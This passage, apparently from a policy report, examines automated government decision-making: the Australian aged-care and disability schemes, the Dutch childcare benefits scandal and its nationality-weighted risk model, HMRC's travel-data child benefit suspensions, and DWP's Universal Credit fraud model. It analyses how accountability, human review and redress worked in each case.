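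The Ombudsman's office did much better here than in 2017, when a different Ombudsman accepted the department's account of Robodebt. This time the office examined what the law allowed assessors to do, a question it could answer without depending on the department's choice of documents. But it still cannot order a change, and older people will have lived with the rule for 14 months before the escalation route is due to open.

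### Automating discretion in the disability scheme

A 2026 bill would extend automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, by letting computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

Software has no state of mind, but *Pintarich* helps explain the last item. Legislation often gives an official a power only if that official "is satisfied" of something, and a court might hold that a computer cannot be satisfied. The definition seems designed to prevent that argument.

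The aged-care Rules replaced judgement with fixed criteria, so the formula at least matches the law it applies. The disability bill would keep the judgement in the legislation but have software exercise it. Suppose an official may grant something if a person has made "reasonable efforts". To automate this, somebody has to define "reasonable efforts" in advance, perhaps as three attempts in six months. A person who made two attempts while in hospital would fail the test, though most officials would have excused them. Australian courts can set aside a decision when an official applies a policy so rigidly that they never consider the individual case, and the drafting guidance warns that automation may apply policy in the same way.

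The 2025 version of that guidance suggested that a department could handle this by writing procedures that identify situations in which the usual decision-maker would always or never be satisfied. This is similar to Finland's reliance on settled practice. The approach works for clear cases, as long as the software sends the others to a person.

Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the minister could automate decisions that ordinarily call for human judgement, in a field where people's most basic rights are at stake. He thought the bill needed much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, argued that averages are a poor basis for decisions about disability because people's circumstances vary so much.

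The case for the bill is largely about scale. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports a speech in which even Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who wants stricter rules, accepted that automation can help the government deliver the disability scheme and handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people alone. Her argument applies best to decisions based on rules, though, and evaluative determinations are by definition not rule-based.

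### One law for all agencies

The Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit these decisions. The government accepted both recommendations in 2023. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the aged-care tool complied with neither.

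Outsiders cannot easily tell where else the problem might arise. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and they did not explain clearly how. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on its use.

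On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill to create one mandatory framework for automated decision-making. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes its main elements as openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, adds that agencies would have to assess risks and, with some exceptions, could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill would not give any agency a new power to automate.

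Chaney argues that the government acts only after a public failure. In aged care, a remedy came only after complaints, an investigation and a government defeat in the Senate, and she says it covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". It does not help jobseekers or disabled people. Organisations representing older and disabled people support stronger safeguards. Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing said that government should not automate important decisions now while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

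The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework. In July 2026 it made the framework one of five priorities for AI safety and assigned the work to the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, consultations were continuing so that the result would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Some care is reasonable, since a single set of rules would have to suit tax, visas, pensions and environmental permits. But the government had already consulted in 2024 and early 2025, and it has kept introducing automation in the meantime. By late November 2026 Chaney's bill was still before parliament, and the government had not introduced one of its own.

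The two approaches may also differ in how widely they apply. According to the 2025 drafting guidance, the Attorney-General's Department planned standard provisions that would apply only when another Act or legislative instrument triggered them. That would let parliament fit the safeguards to each scheme, but a department that did not want them could try to leave the trigger out of its bill. Chaney's framework would apply across government from the start.

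Both would need a careful definition of what counts as automated. The planned framework was to cover administrative action taken "using automated systems", which could mean any decision made with computer support or only decisions that a computer makes by itself. On the narrow reading, the framework might not cover the aged-care tool, because a delegate formally makes every decision.

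## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority treated many parents who had made small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims as if they had committed fraud. This harmed tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes. The authority also used a machine-learning model to choose which claims its staff should check, and the model was more likely to select applicants who were not Dutch. The model did not determine how much anyone had to repay, and many families came under investigation in other ways, though the affair has become a standard example of a harmful government algorithm.

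### How the model chose applications

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, pays it in advance and works out the final amount later. The benefit covers up to 96% of childcare costs for the poorest families and a third for the richest. Software calculates each award and, once a month, turns the waiting drafts into formal decisions, so for most parents the decision is fully automated.

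From 2013 a risk model held some drafts back for a person to check. The most detailed account of it is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority published in July 2020. The model worked as follows:

1. The office trained it on earlier applications that were known to be correct or incorrect.
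2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave a value to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.
3. Each month the software scored every application from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff. (The office also described the rule as everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.)

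One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score without other indicators. Foreign nationals must live in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office could have used less intrusive information, and that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

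The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The office did not cite discrimination as a reason.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a black box that could change how it worked without anyone programming the changes. That is true of the training, but each round produced a scorecard that people could read. Investigators obtained eight of them, covering March 2016 to April 2019. Someone at the benefits office could therefore have seen that nationality was a factor and removed it, so the model was not an uncontrollable learning machine of the kind Matthias described.

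### What reviewers could see

An official who received a high-scoring application had full formal power over it and could check the data, telephone the parent, ask for documents, and approve or change the award. But the official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

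This made it hard to disagree with the model. If an official had known that the model picked a family because its childcare was 80 kilometres away, one telephone call might have established that the mother worked nearby. Without a reason, the official had to look for anything that might be wrong. A search through a year's contracts, timesheets and payments will often find something, and that fault could appear to confirm the model's suspicion even if it had nothing to do with the score. An official who found nothing could not tell whether the model was mistaken or the problem was still hidden. (Researchers have since run experiments on whether Dutch civil servants correct automated advice.)

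The office kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the training data. If these included the results of the manual checks, the model would have learned partly from its own selections. Checking more foreign applicants would have uncovered more of their small mistakes, making foreign applicants look riskier.

Parents knew even less than the reviewers. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions to parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing.

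### Full repayment for small faults

A family could lose the whole benefit if a signature was missing from a childcare contract, or if the parent paid their own share of the cost late or only in part. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 96% of it, or €14,400. The parent should pay the other €600 but pays only €300. The office would demand all €14,400 back. If it had based the benefit on the €14,700 actually paid, the parent would have been entitled to €14,112 and had to repay €288.

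The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this approach for years. *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021), a letter from the public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), sets out the court's case law. The court held that the legislation left no room to count the costs a parent had demonstrably paid, and that the office could not reduce or waive the debt or recover it from anyone else. This applied even if a childminding agency had caused the fault and received the money. When lower courts took a milder view, the Council of State overturned their rulings.

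On 23 October 2019 the Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned its own case law in two rulings and required the benefits office to weigh the consequences for the parent. The office could apparently have read the legislation that way earlier, but an official who asked a parent for only €288 before then would have gone against the court. Reviewers could overrule the model in an individual case but not the repayment rule.

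The tax authority added a harsh rule of its own. It automatically classed parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence if it had labelled them as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000. These parents could not repay in instalments. The authority adopted the rule to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly, and nobody checked what the parents had intended. Poorer parents were especially likely to exceed the limit because they had received the largest benefits.

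### Investigations of whole groups

Political pressure to find benefit fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, CAF, to pursue people who organised such fraud. The team mostly investigated childminding agencies, acting on tips from the police, municipal health services and others. The authority expected its fraud detection to recover enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to keep pursuing repayments that it should have dropped.

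When the team suspected an agency, the benefits office stopped payments to all the parents who used it and demanded proof that they had been entitled to benefits in earlier years. Officials talked of an "80/20" split, in which the approach would be justified in 80% of cases and people acting in good faith would suffer in the rest. They had recognised this risk by 2013 or 2014.

Ordinary software made matters worse. The legislation allowed the office to suspend payments during an investigation, but its computer system could only stop them. Staff therefore cut the advances of entire groups of families to zero for the rest of the year. The office assumed this was allowed because parents would notice no difference, but the Council of State ruled in March 2017 that the practice did not fit the legislation.

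Staff also searched by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In 2013 the office ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality. An employee later deleted the queries, citing data protection rules, so the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could not establish whether the office had run them every month. The tax authority told the regulator that the risk model had not selected any of the group investigations, although the CAF team sometimes looked up parents' scores to add to a tip it already had.

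### The Palmen memorandum

Sandra Palmen became the benefits office's technical coordinator, a senior legal role, in September 2016. A manager soon asked her to look at CAF 11, an investigation of one agency that affected about 300 parents. On 10 March 2017, two days after the Council of State's ruling on stopped payments, she wrote a memo on the case. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and advised it to uphold the parents' complaints and compensate them through a settlement.

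PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, describes what happened next. One of the office's managers called the memorandum important but wanted a sentence changed. Palmen had written that she would have advised against appealing to the Council of State. The new version said that the office could or should have made a different choice. The management team discussed the memorandum at an away day on 14 March and agreed to improve how the office handled CAF cases and to negotiate with the lawyer who represented some of the parents.

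The talks failed because the office would not compensate parents until they supplied evidence of their entitlement. The lawyer wanted one settlement for all of them, and objected that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems. The office's negotiators also worried that a settlement would leave parents with no right to appeal. The lawyer suspended the talks in June 2017. In August, the National Ombudsman published a report that criticised the office's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh. New contact after the report also failed.

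Much like the departmental lawyers in Robodebt, Palmen could see what was wrong but had no power to pay anyone or stop anything. The managers who had some of that power responded to her memorandum with a process review, which took until June 2018, and an offer that kept the demand she had wanted them to drop.

The memorandum then became hard to find. It had no date, addressee or named author, and no one gave it to the management team's secretary to file. Auditors searching for documents on CAF 11 in 2018 checked only file and folder names. In June 2019 another internal review found that the original investigation of the agency was unsound. State secretary Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible, asked whether anyone had raised doubts before, and officials circulated the memorandum among themselves. A draft briefing sheet mentioned it, but three days later a sheet on a different subject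 replaced that draft. PwC found no clear explanation for the replacement. One official asked a colleague not to store the memorandum in the ministry's document system, and later said this was meant to keep the reconstruction of events clean.

In August 2020 Palmen sent the memorandum to the official collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry. That official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked only for information that had reached the deputy director-general or above. This criterion excluded any warning that middle managers had kept to themselves. Parliament obtained the memorandum only after some members noticed a reference to it in the draft briefing sheet.

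PwC found no evidence that Snel, the finance minister or the two most senior civil servants ever received it. This account is incomplete because one former manager refused to be interviewed. But secrecy cannot fully explain the lack of action. Officials told PwC that the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report, both public in 2017, already contained the same points. Yet the government did not move towards compensating the parents until 2019.

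### Findings and fines

*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), the report of a parliamentary committee that held hearings in 2020, criticised ministers and civil servants, but also parliament for passing such rigid legislation and the administrative courts for failing to protect people from it. In February 2024, a wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), which also found fault with all three branches of the state and warned that something similar could happen again.

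Parliament had therefore investigated a failure to which it had contributed. This was better than no investigation, and the 2020 committee did criticize the legislature, but outside parliament only voters could impose consequences on its members.

The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was a more independent forum, but like the Australian Ombudsman it depended at first on what the agency told it. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote that it had no data on any second nationality held by Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. The AP then inspected the office's systems and found second nationalities still stored there. It held the finance minister legally responsible for the data.

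The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the FSV. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on the list, so the second fine came to less than €14 per person. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* adds that the list had no basis in law and that many entries were wrong. A fine on a tax authority moves public money from one part of the state to another. It officially establishes that the authority broke the law, but it is unlikely to affect any individual official much.

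### Resignation, prosecution and discipline

Snel resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the first parliamentary report. Political accountability worked, in that parliament questioned the government and the government fell, but the consequences for prime minister Mark Rutte were short-lived, since he later formed a new government with the same four parties.

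Two of Rutte's junior ministers had reported the tax authority to the public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) in May 2020, on suspicion of extortion by officials and discrimination. In January 2021 the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. An official commits extortion by demanding or withholding money as if it were owed to the state, while knowing that it is not. The stopped payments did not fit this definition because they were money the state owed to parents. The repayment demands did not fit either, because officials had applied the law as the Council of State then interpreted it. The prosecutors also considered coercion through abuse of authority, but saw no sign that officials had deliberately exceeded their powers.

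An advisory committee had concluded that the benefits office deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and went beyond them. The prosecutors had read the committee's work, but its conclusion about the office's general approach did not prove that a particular official knew a particular demand was unlawful. The Council of State's case law protected these officials almost completely, since they could hardly have known that a debt was false when the highest court would have upheld it.

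Victims challenged the decision at the appeal court in The Hague, which ruled on 13 July 2022. The finance ministry's two state secretaries, van Rij and de Vries (2022), summarised the ruling for parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*. The court found a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had committed criminal discrimination from November 2013 until 2019, while it used the blacklist. But prosecutors could not bring a case because the authority has immunity as part of the state, and anything before 2016 was also too old to prosecute. The court thought there was too little evidence of extortion and coercion even without these barriers. Nobody could appeal against the ruling.

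Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, reported that the individual officials in principle share the state's immunity. Under Finland's constitution, by contrast, anyone wronged by an official can demand that the official be punished. The usual justification for the state's immunity is that ministers already answer to parliament. Ministers do not have this immunity, but according to Silvis in *Aangifte tegen bewindspersonen in de Toeslagenaffaire*, only the government or the lower house of parliament can order their prosecution. Neither has ordered a prosecution.

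Officials were unlikely to be disciplined either. The finance ministry told its staff that it would not use PwC's findings in disciplinary proceedings unless they pointed to intent or a suspected crime. The consultants named only ministers and Palmen, the official who had given the right advice, and did not judge anyone's conduct. These limits probably made people more willing to talk, and 38 of them gave interviews. But they also meant that the most detailed account of how the warning failed could not lead to consequences for managers who had only been careless.

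### Compensation

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that sum or more, according to Amnesty International. Those payments alone come to at least €570 million. Many more families have qualified since, and the expected cost of the scheme has risen to several billion euros.

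A flat payment is quick, but it gives too little to people who lost a house and gives some others far more than they lost. Parents who want more must have their losses assessed individually, and some have waited years. Amnesty International also objected that the scheme offered no compensation specifically for discrimination. In 2023 the state accepted legal liability for the decisions covered by the scheme's compensation offers, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house.

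Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for the scheme. In September 2025, officials warned in an internal memo that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases. According to de Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, her ministry said the memo had never reached her.

### Whether the algorithm was to blame

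Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination" (quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The case for this view is strong with regard to selection. Whether anyone checked an application mattered a great deal, because a missing signature could cost a family a year's benefit. If two parents had made the same mistake, the one with the low score would receive the money automatically, while the one with the high score might lose it all. Nationality helped determine the scores, and the reviewer had no way of noticing this.

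The model seems unlikely to have caused most of the harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff about 8,400 in seven years. Even if each had involved a different family and led to a false accusation, that would be a fifth of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by mid-2021. The share could be higher if the office often checked more than 100. But the tax authority started its group investigations from tips about agencies, and its staff searched for Ghanaians without using a learning model. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

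It also helps to consider what would have happened if the office had changed only one thing:

| Change | What would have remained |
| --- | --- |
| No risk model | Full repayment for any small fault that staff found, and group investigations |
| No full repayment rule | Discriminatory checks and delayed payments, but much smaller debts |
| No group investigations | Full repayment for parents whom the model or staff selected individually |

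The repayment rule, which people made and kept in place, did the most financial damage. The model caused part of the discrimination. Calling the whole affair an algorithmic failure directs attention to the model's developers, when managers, ministers, legislators and judges had far more power to end it. It also suggests the wrong remedy. With an explanation of each score, a reviewer would have known why the model had picked the family in the example above, but would still have had to ask for all €14,400 back.

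## Britain: benefit decisions prompted by data matching and risk models

British agencies use software to flag suspicious benefit claimants, and leave the formal decision to an official. In 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for almost 24,000 families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. Most turned out to be entitled to it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Both agencies say the software does not make the decisions.

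### How a missing return flight looked like emigration

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, and in general they must live in the UK. Parents do not have to confirm that they are still entitled until a child turns 16, so HMRC may hear nothing for years from a family that has emigrated. To find such families, it arranged to use travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by parliament's spending auditor, describes the procedure:

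1. HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses.
2. The Home Office compared these with the passenger details that airlines supply before a flight.
3. It returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
4. HMRC removed some names after checking its own records. It suspended payments to the rest and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

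The Home Office does not collect border-control data when people leave the country, and its records of arrivals were not on the system it used for sharing data. The matching therefore relied on airline data, which show only that someone meant to travel. People who flew out and came back by ferry looked like emigrants because the data showed no return journey, as did people who flew from Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who also looked like emigrants, although they never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

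HMRC knew that the records could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs of a current British job, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claimants ineligible.

### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. They also agreed on a new 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC did not test the letter on claimants.

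In a third change, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer search could pick up trips that a 12-month search would have missed. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reports that Sharna Vincent received a letter in October 2025 about a trip to Portugal that her family had cancelled two years earlier because of illness.

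Nobody was responsible for approving or rejecting the workshop's decisions. HMRC had not appointed a senior responsible owner, the official who normally answers for a government project. Under the appointment letter in Schofield and Smallwood's *Service Modernisation Programme* (2023), the owner of a DWP project is "directly accountable". A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the results, and HMRC did not tell it about the changes. The board therefore backed the rollout based on a pilot whose main safeguard HMRC had already decided to move.

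HMRC told the auditors that staff suspended each payment manually and took account of circumstances such as a request for more time. But the payment stopped when the first letter went out, before a parent could ask for more time. Staff could decline to suspend a payment, but without the payroll check they had little reason to.

### How many families were entitled

Press reports in autumn 2025 put the number of families at about 23,500. The auditors' count is 23,794, and by April 2026 HMRC had reached these results:

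| Result | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared by a late payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed as eligible in other ways | 8,829 | 37% |
| Confirmed as ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

HMRC had therefore stopped payments to at least 14,156 claimants whom it later accepted as eligible. Neither main total is exact. HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been living in Britain. It also began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of those it accepted may have been abroad.

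Moving the payroll check was a bad mistake, but it explains less than two-fifths of the wrong suspensions. The other 8,829 claimants would probably have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. It had done the same in the pilot, where 39% of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible. HMRC saw the other 61% as support for immediate suspension.

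HMRC was also slow to use its power to stop opening enquiries. By its own account, it realised around mid-October that it had to act, because so many claimants were telephoning, but it did not stop until the end of the month. In the two weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, it opened 9,839 enquiries, about 41% of the total.

HMRC then apologised, restored payments and offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC pointed to the low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. The total is weak evidence of that experience, since parents had to ask for the money and prove their loss or distress.

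### HMRC's answers to parliament

John-Paul Marks, the civil servant who heads HMRC, answered for the scheme to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. HMRC had restored more than 3,600 payments by November 2025, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. By January the figure was about 17,000, and Marks said HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants, just under 5%, in breach of the rules (PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026)). In March he corrected the figures to 13,700 eligible claimants and 9,600 ineligible. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of his letter, attributes the difference to errors in recording data.

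The January figures made HMRC look worse than it was, so it was evidently not hiding anything. But for about two months the committee judged the scheme on badly wrong numbers, and the head of HMRC did not know how well the scheme had worked.

Marks had the authority to change or stop the scheme and had to explain it in public, so there was no accountability gap in the strict sense. Responsibility below him was much less clear. HMRC told the auditors staff at the workshop had felt empowered to make the changes, but its internal audit found they had done so at too low a level and without enough scrutiny.

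The scheme restarted in March 2026 under a new working group led by a director. Staff check payroll records first, and claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. The travel data now cover ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland. HMRC opened 50 new enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April.

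That pace is well below what HMRC needs to meet its savings forecast. The forecast of £366 million over five years assumes about 75,000 ineligible claims, or 15,000 a year. Even at the pilot's success rate, HMRC would have to open about 470 enquiries a week. It plans to expand as experienced staff arrive. It dropped the check in 2025 because it was short of those staff.

### What the Universal Credit model scores

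New Universal Credit claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It once required everyone to attend an appointment before receiving an advance. After it began taking requests online, auditors found about 100,000 suspected frauds in 18 months.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that learned from the outcomes of past requests for Universal Credit advances and estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the available information on requests that the model classes as high-risk and approves or declines the advance, according to the model's entry in the government's register of algorithms, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

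The employee does not see a risk score and is not told that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in control cases so that staff cannot assume every request is suspicious. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but, as in the Dutch benefits office, reviewers cannot check the particular detail that raised the score. How well the precaution works also depends on how many control cases staff receive, and DWP withholds details of how widely it uses the model.

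### "Always a human intervention"

DWP says its "ultimate safeguard" is that a person, rather than the model, always makes the decision. For refusals this appears to be true. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's permanent secretary, wrote that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way.

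Some Universal Credit advances are paid without an official's decision. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the published fairness assessment, compares flagged requests with those that are "approved automatically". When neither the model nor the other fraud controls flag a request, the money usually goes out the same day. Few claimants would complain about that, but if a fraudulent request gets through, there is no caseworker who can explain why it was approved.

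The model also determines who has to wait, and a reviewer who approves a flagged request cannot undo the delay. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that no control had stopped. That is minor next to losing child benefit for several weeks, but a day matters to someone with no money for food. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused.

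A reviewer also cannot correct the selection. The fairness assessment compares how likely the model was to flag each group's requests and how likely staff were to reject the requests it flagged. A value of 1 means no difference between groups.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff rejected a flagged request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
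| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |

(The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data, so its figures are unreliable.)

Suppose the model flags 1,000 requests from UK nationals, and staff reject 30% of them and clear the other 700. If foreign nationals made the same total number of requests as UK nationals, the model would flag 2,270 of theirs, and staff would reject about 29% of those and clear about 1,610. Foreign nationals are therefore about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped and then cleared, and the ratio would not fall below 2.27 whatever the true rejection rate. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio is at least 2.8. Perfect reviewers would not remove this difference, because it comes from the model's flagging, which happens before they see the case.

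DWP argues that some disparity is to be expected because fraud is not evenly spread and fraudsters lie about their circumstances. This is partly persuasive for nationality, since staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at nearly the same rate. It is not persuasive for older claimants, whom the model flagged more often even though staff refused a smaller share of their flagged requests. The comparison also counts a flag as correct whenever staff refused the payment, so any prejudice among reviewers would make the model look more accurate.

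The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model. It could not test for discrimination by race, sex or disability because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs in evidence that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

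*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. After a visit, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. It cannot publish the evidence because it is classified. Even if the IMA is right, other details of a claim can be more common among foreign nationals and produce much the same pattern.

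DWP also sends reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests that the model did not flag, and uses it to calculate that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. But Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how much fraud there is in advances. DWP therefore cannot say what share of that fraud the model catches.

### Small savings and new models

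According to Schofield, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, while DWP's wider controls prevented far greater losses. DWP would not tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. A fair comparison would include the old system of compulsory appointments, which delayed everyone.

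The model was still in use in April 2026, and in July the permanent secretary wrote to MPs about its effectiveness (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more models in development and testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for review. DWP again says that staff will make all decisions. A mistaken flag could matter more for existing claimants, because they already depend on the benefit.

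In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and so gave none of the figures. The reply may be literally correct, since the advances model sends a request to someone who decides on a payment.

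### How the head of a department answers for spending

British civil servants normally speak to parliament on behalf of ministers, but spending is the main exception. The Treasury appoints each department's permanent secretary as its accounting officer, who is personally answerable to parliament for whether spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. An accounting officer who thinks that a minister's plan fails these tests must ask for a written direction before carrying it out. The minister then takes responsibility, and the auditors and the Public Accounts Committee are told of the direction.

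The accounting officer has most of the powers that a caseworker lacks, including the authority to have a model changed or switched off. The MPs who question the accounting officer are also well informed, because the National Audit Office examines the department's books first, but they have less power to impose consequences. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) qualified DWP's accounts for the 38th year because of fraud and error, which suggests that departments can tolerate this form of criticism.

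It also directs attention mainly to money, because a wrong payment breaks the spending rules but a day's delay or uneven suspicion does not. The auditors had qualified HMRC's accounts over child benefit for 2023–24 and 2024–25, so HMRC had good reason to look for overpayments and no comparable pressure to count the families whose payments it would wrongly suspend.

Departments also influence who gets the blame. DWP records some overpayments as claimants' errors when people misreport income from other benefits, even though its own records contain the correct figure. The head of the National Audit Office, Gareth Davies, has argued since 2018–19 that these are official errors.

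The National Audit Office told HMRC to measure claimants' experience as well as savings. The Public Accounts Committee asked DWP to report every year on how data analytics affect vulnerable claimants and protected groups. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised DWP's first response, which mentioned a fairness analysis without publishing the results. DWP published detailed results in July 2025, more than three years after it began using the model.

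### The test of meaningful human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Before then, data protection law generally prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they had legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions included decisions authorised by legislation, and section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already let computers make benefit decisions.

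The new act generally permits such decisions but restricts them more tightly when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

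A DWP employee who reviews the information without seeing a score, and is free to approve the payment, probably meets the test. HMRC's 2025 suspensions came before the new rules, but would have been hard to judge under them. Losing child benefit is clearly significant, and the temporary staff had little besides the match on which to base an independent judgement. The 2026 procedure is easier to defend, because the official has the payroll check and the claimant has a month to reply.

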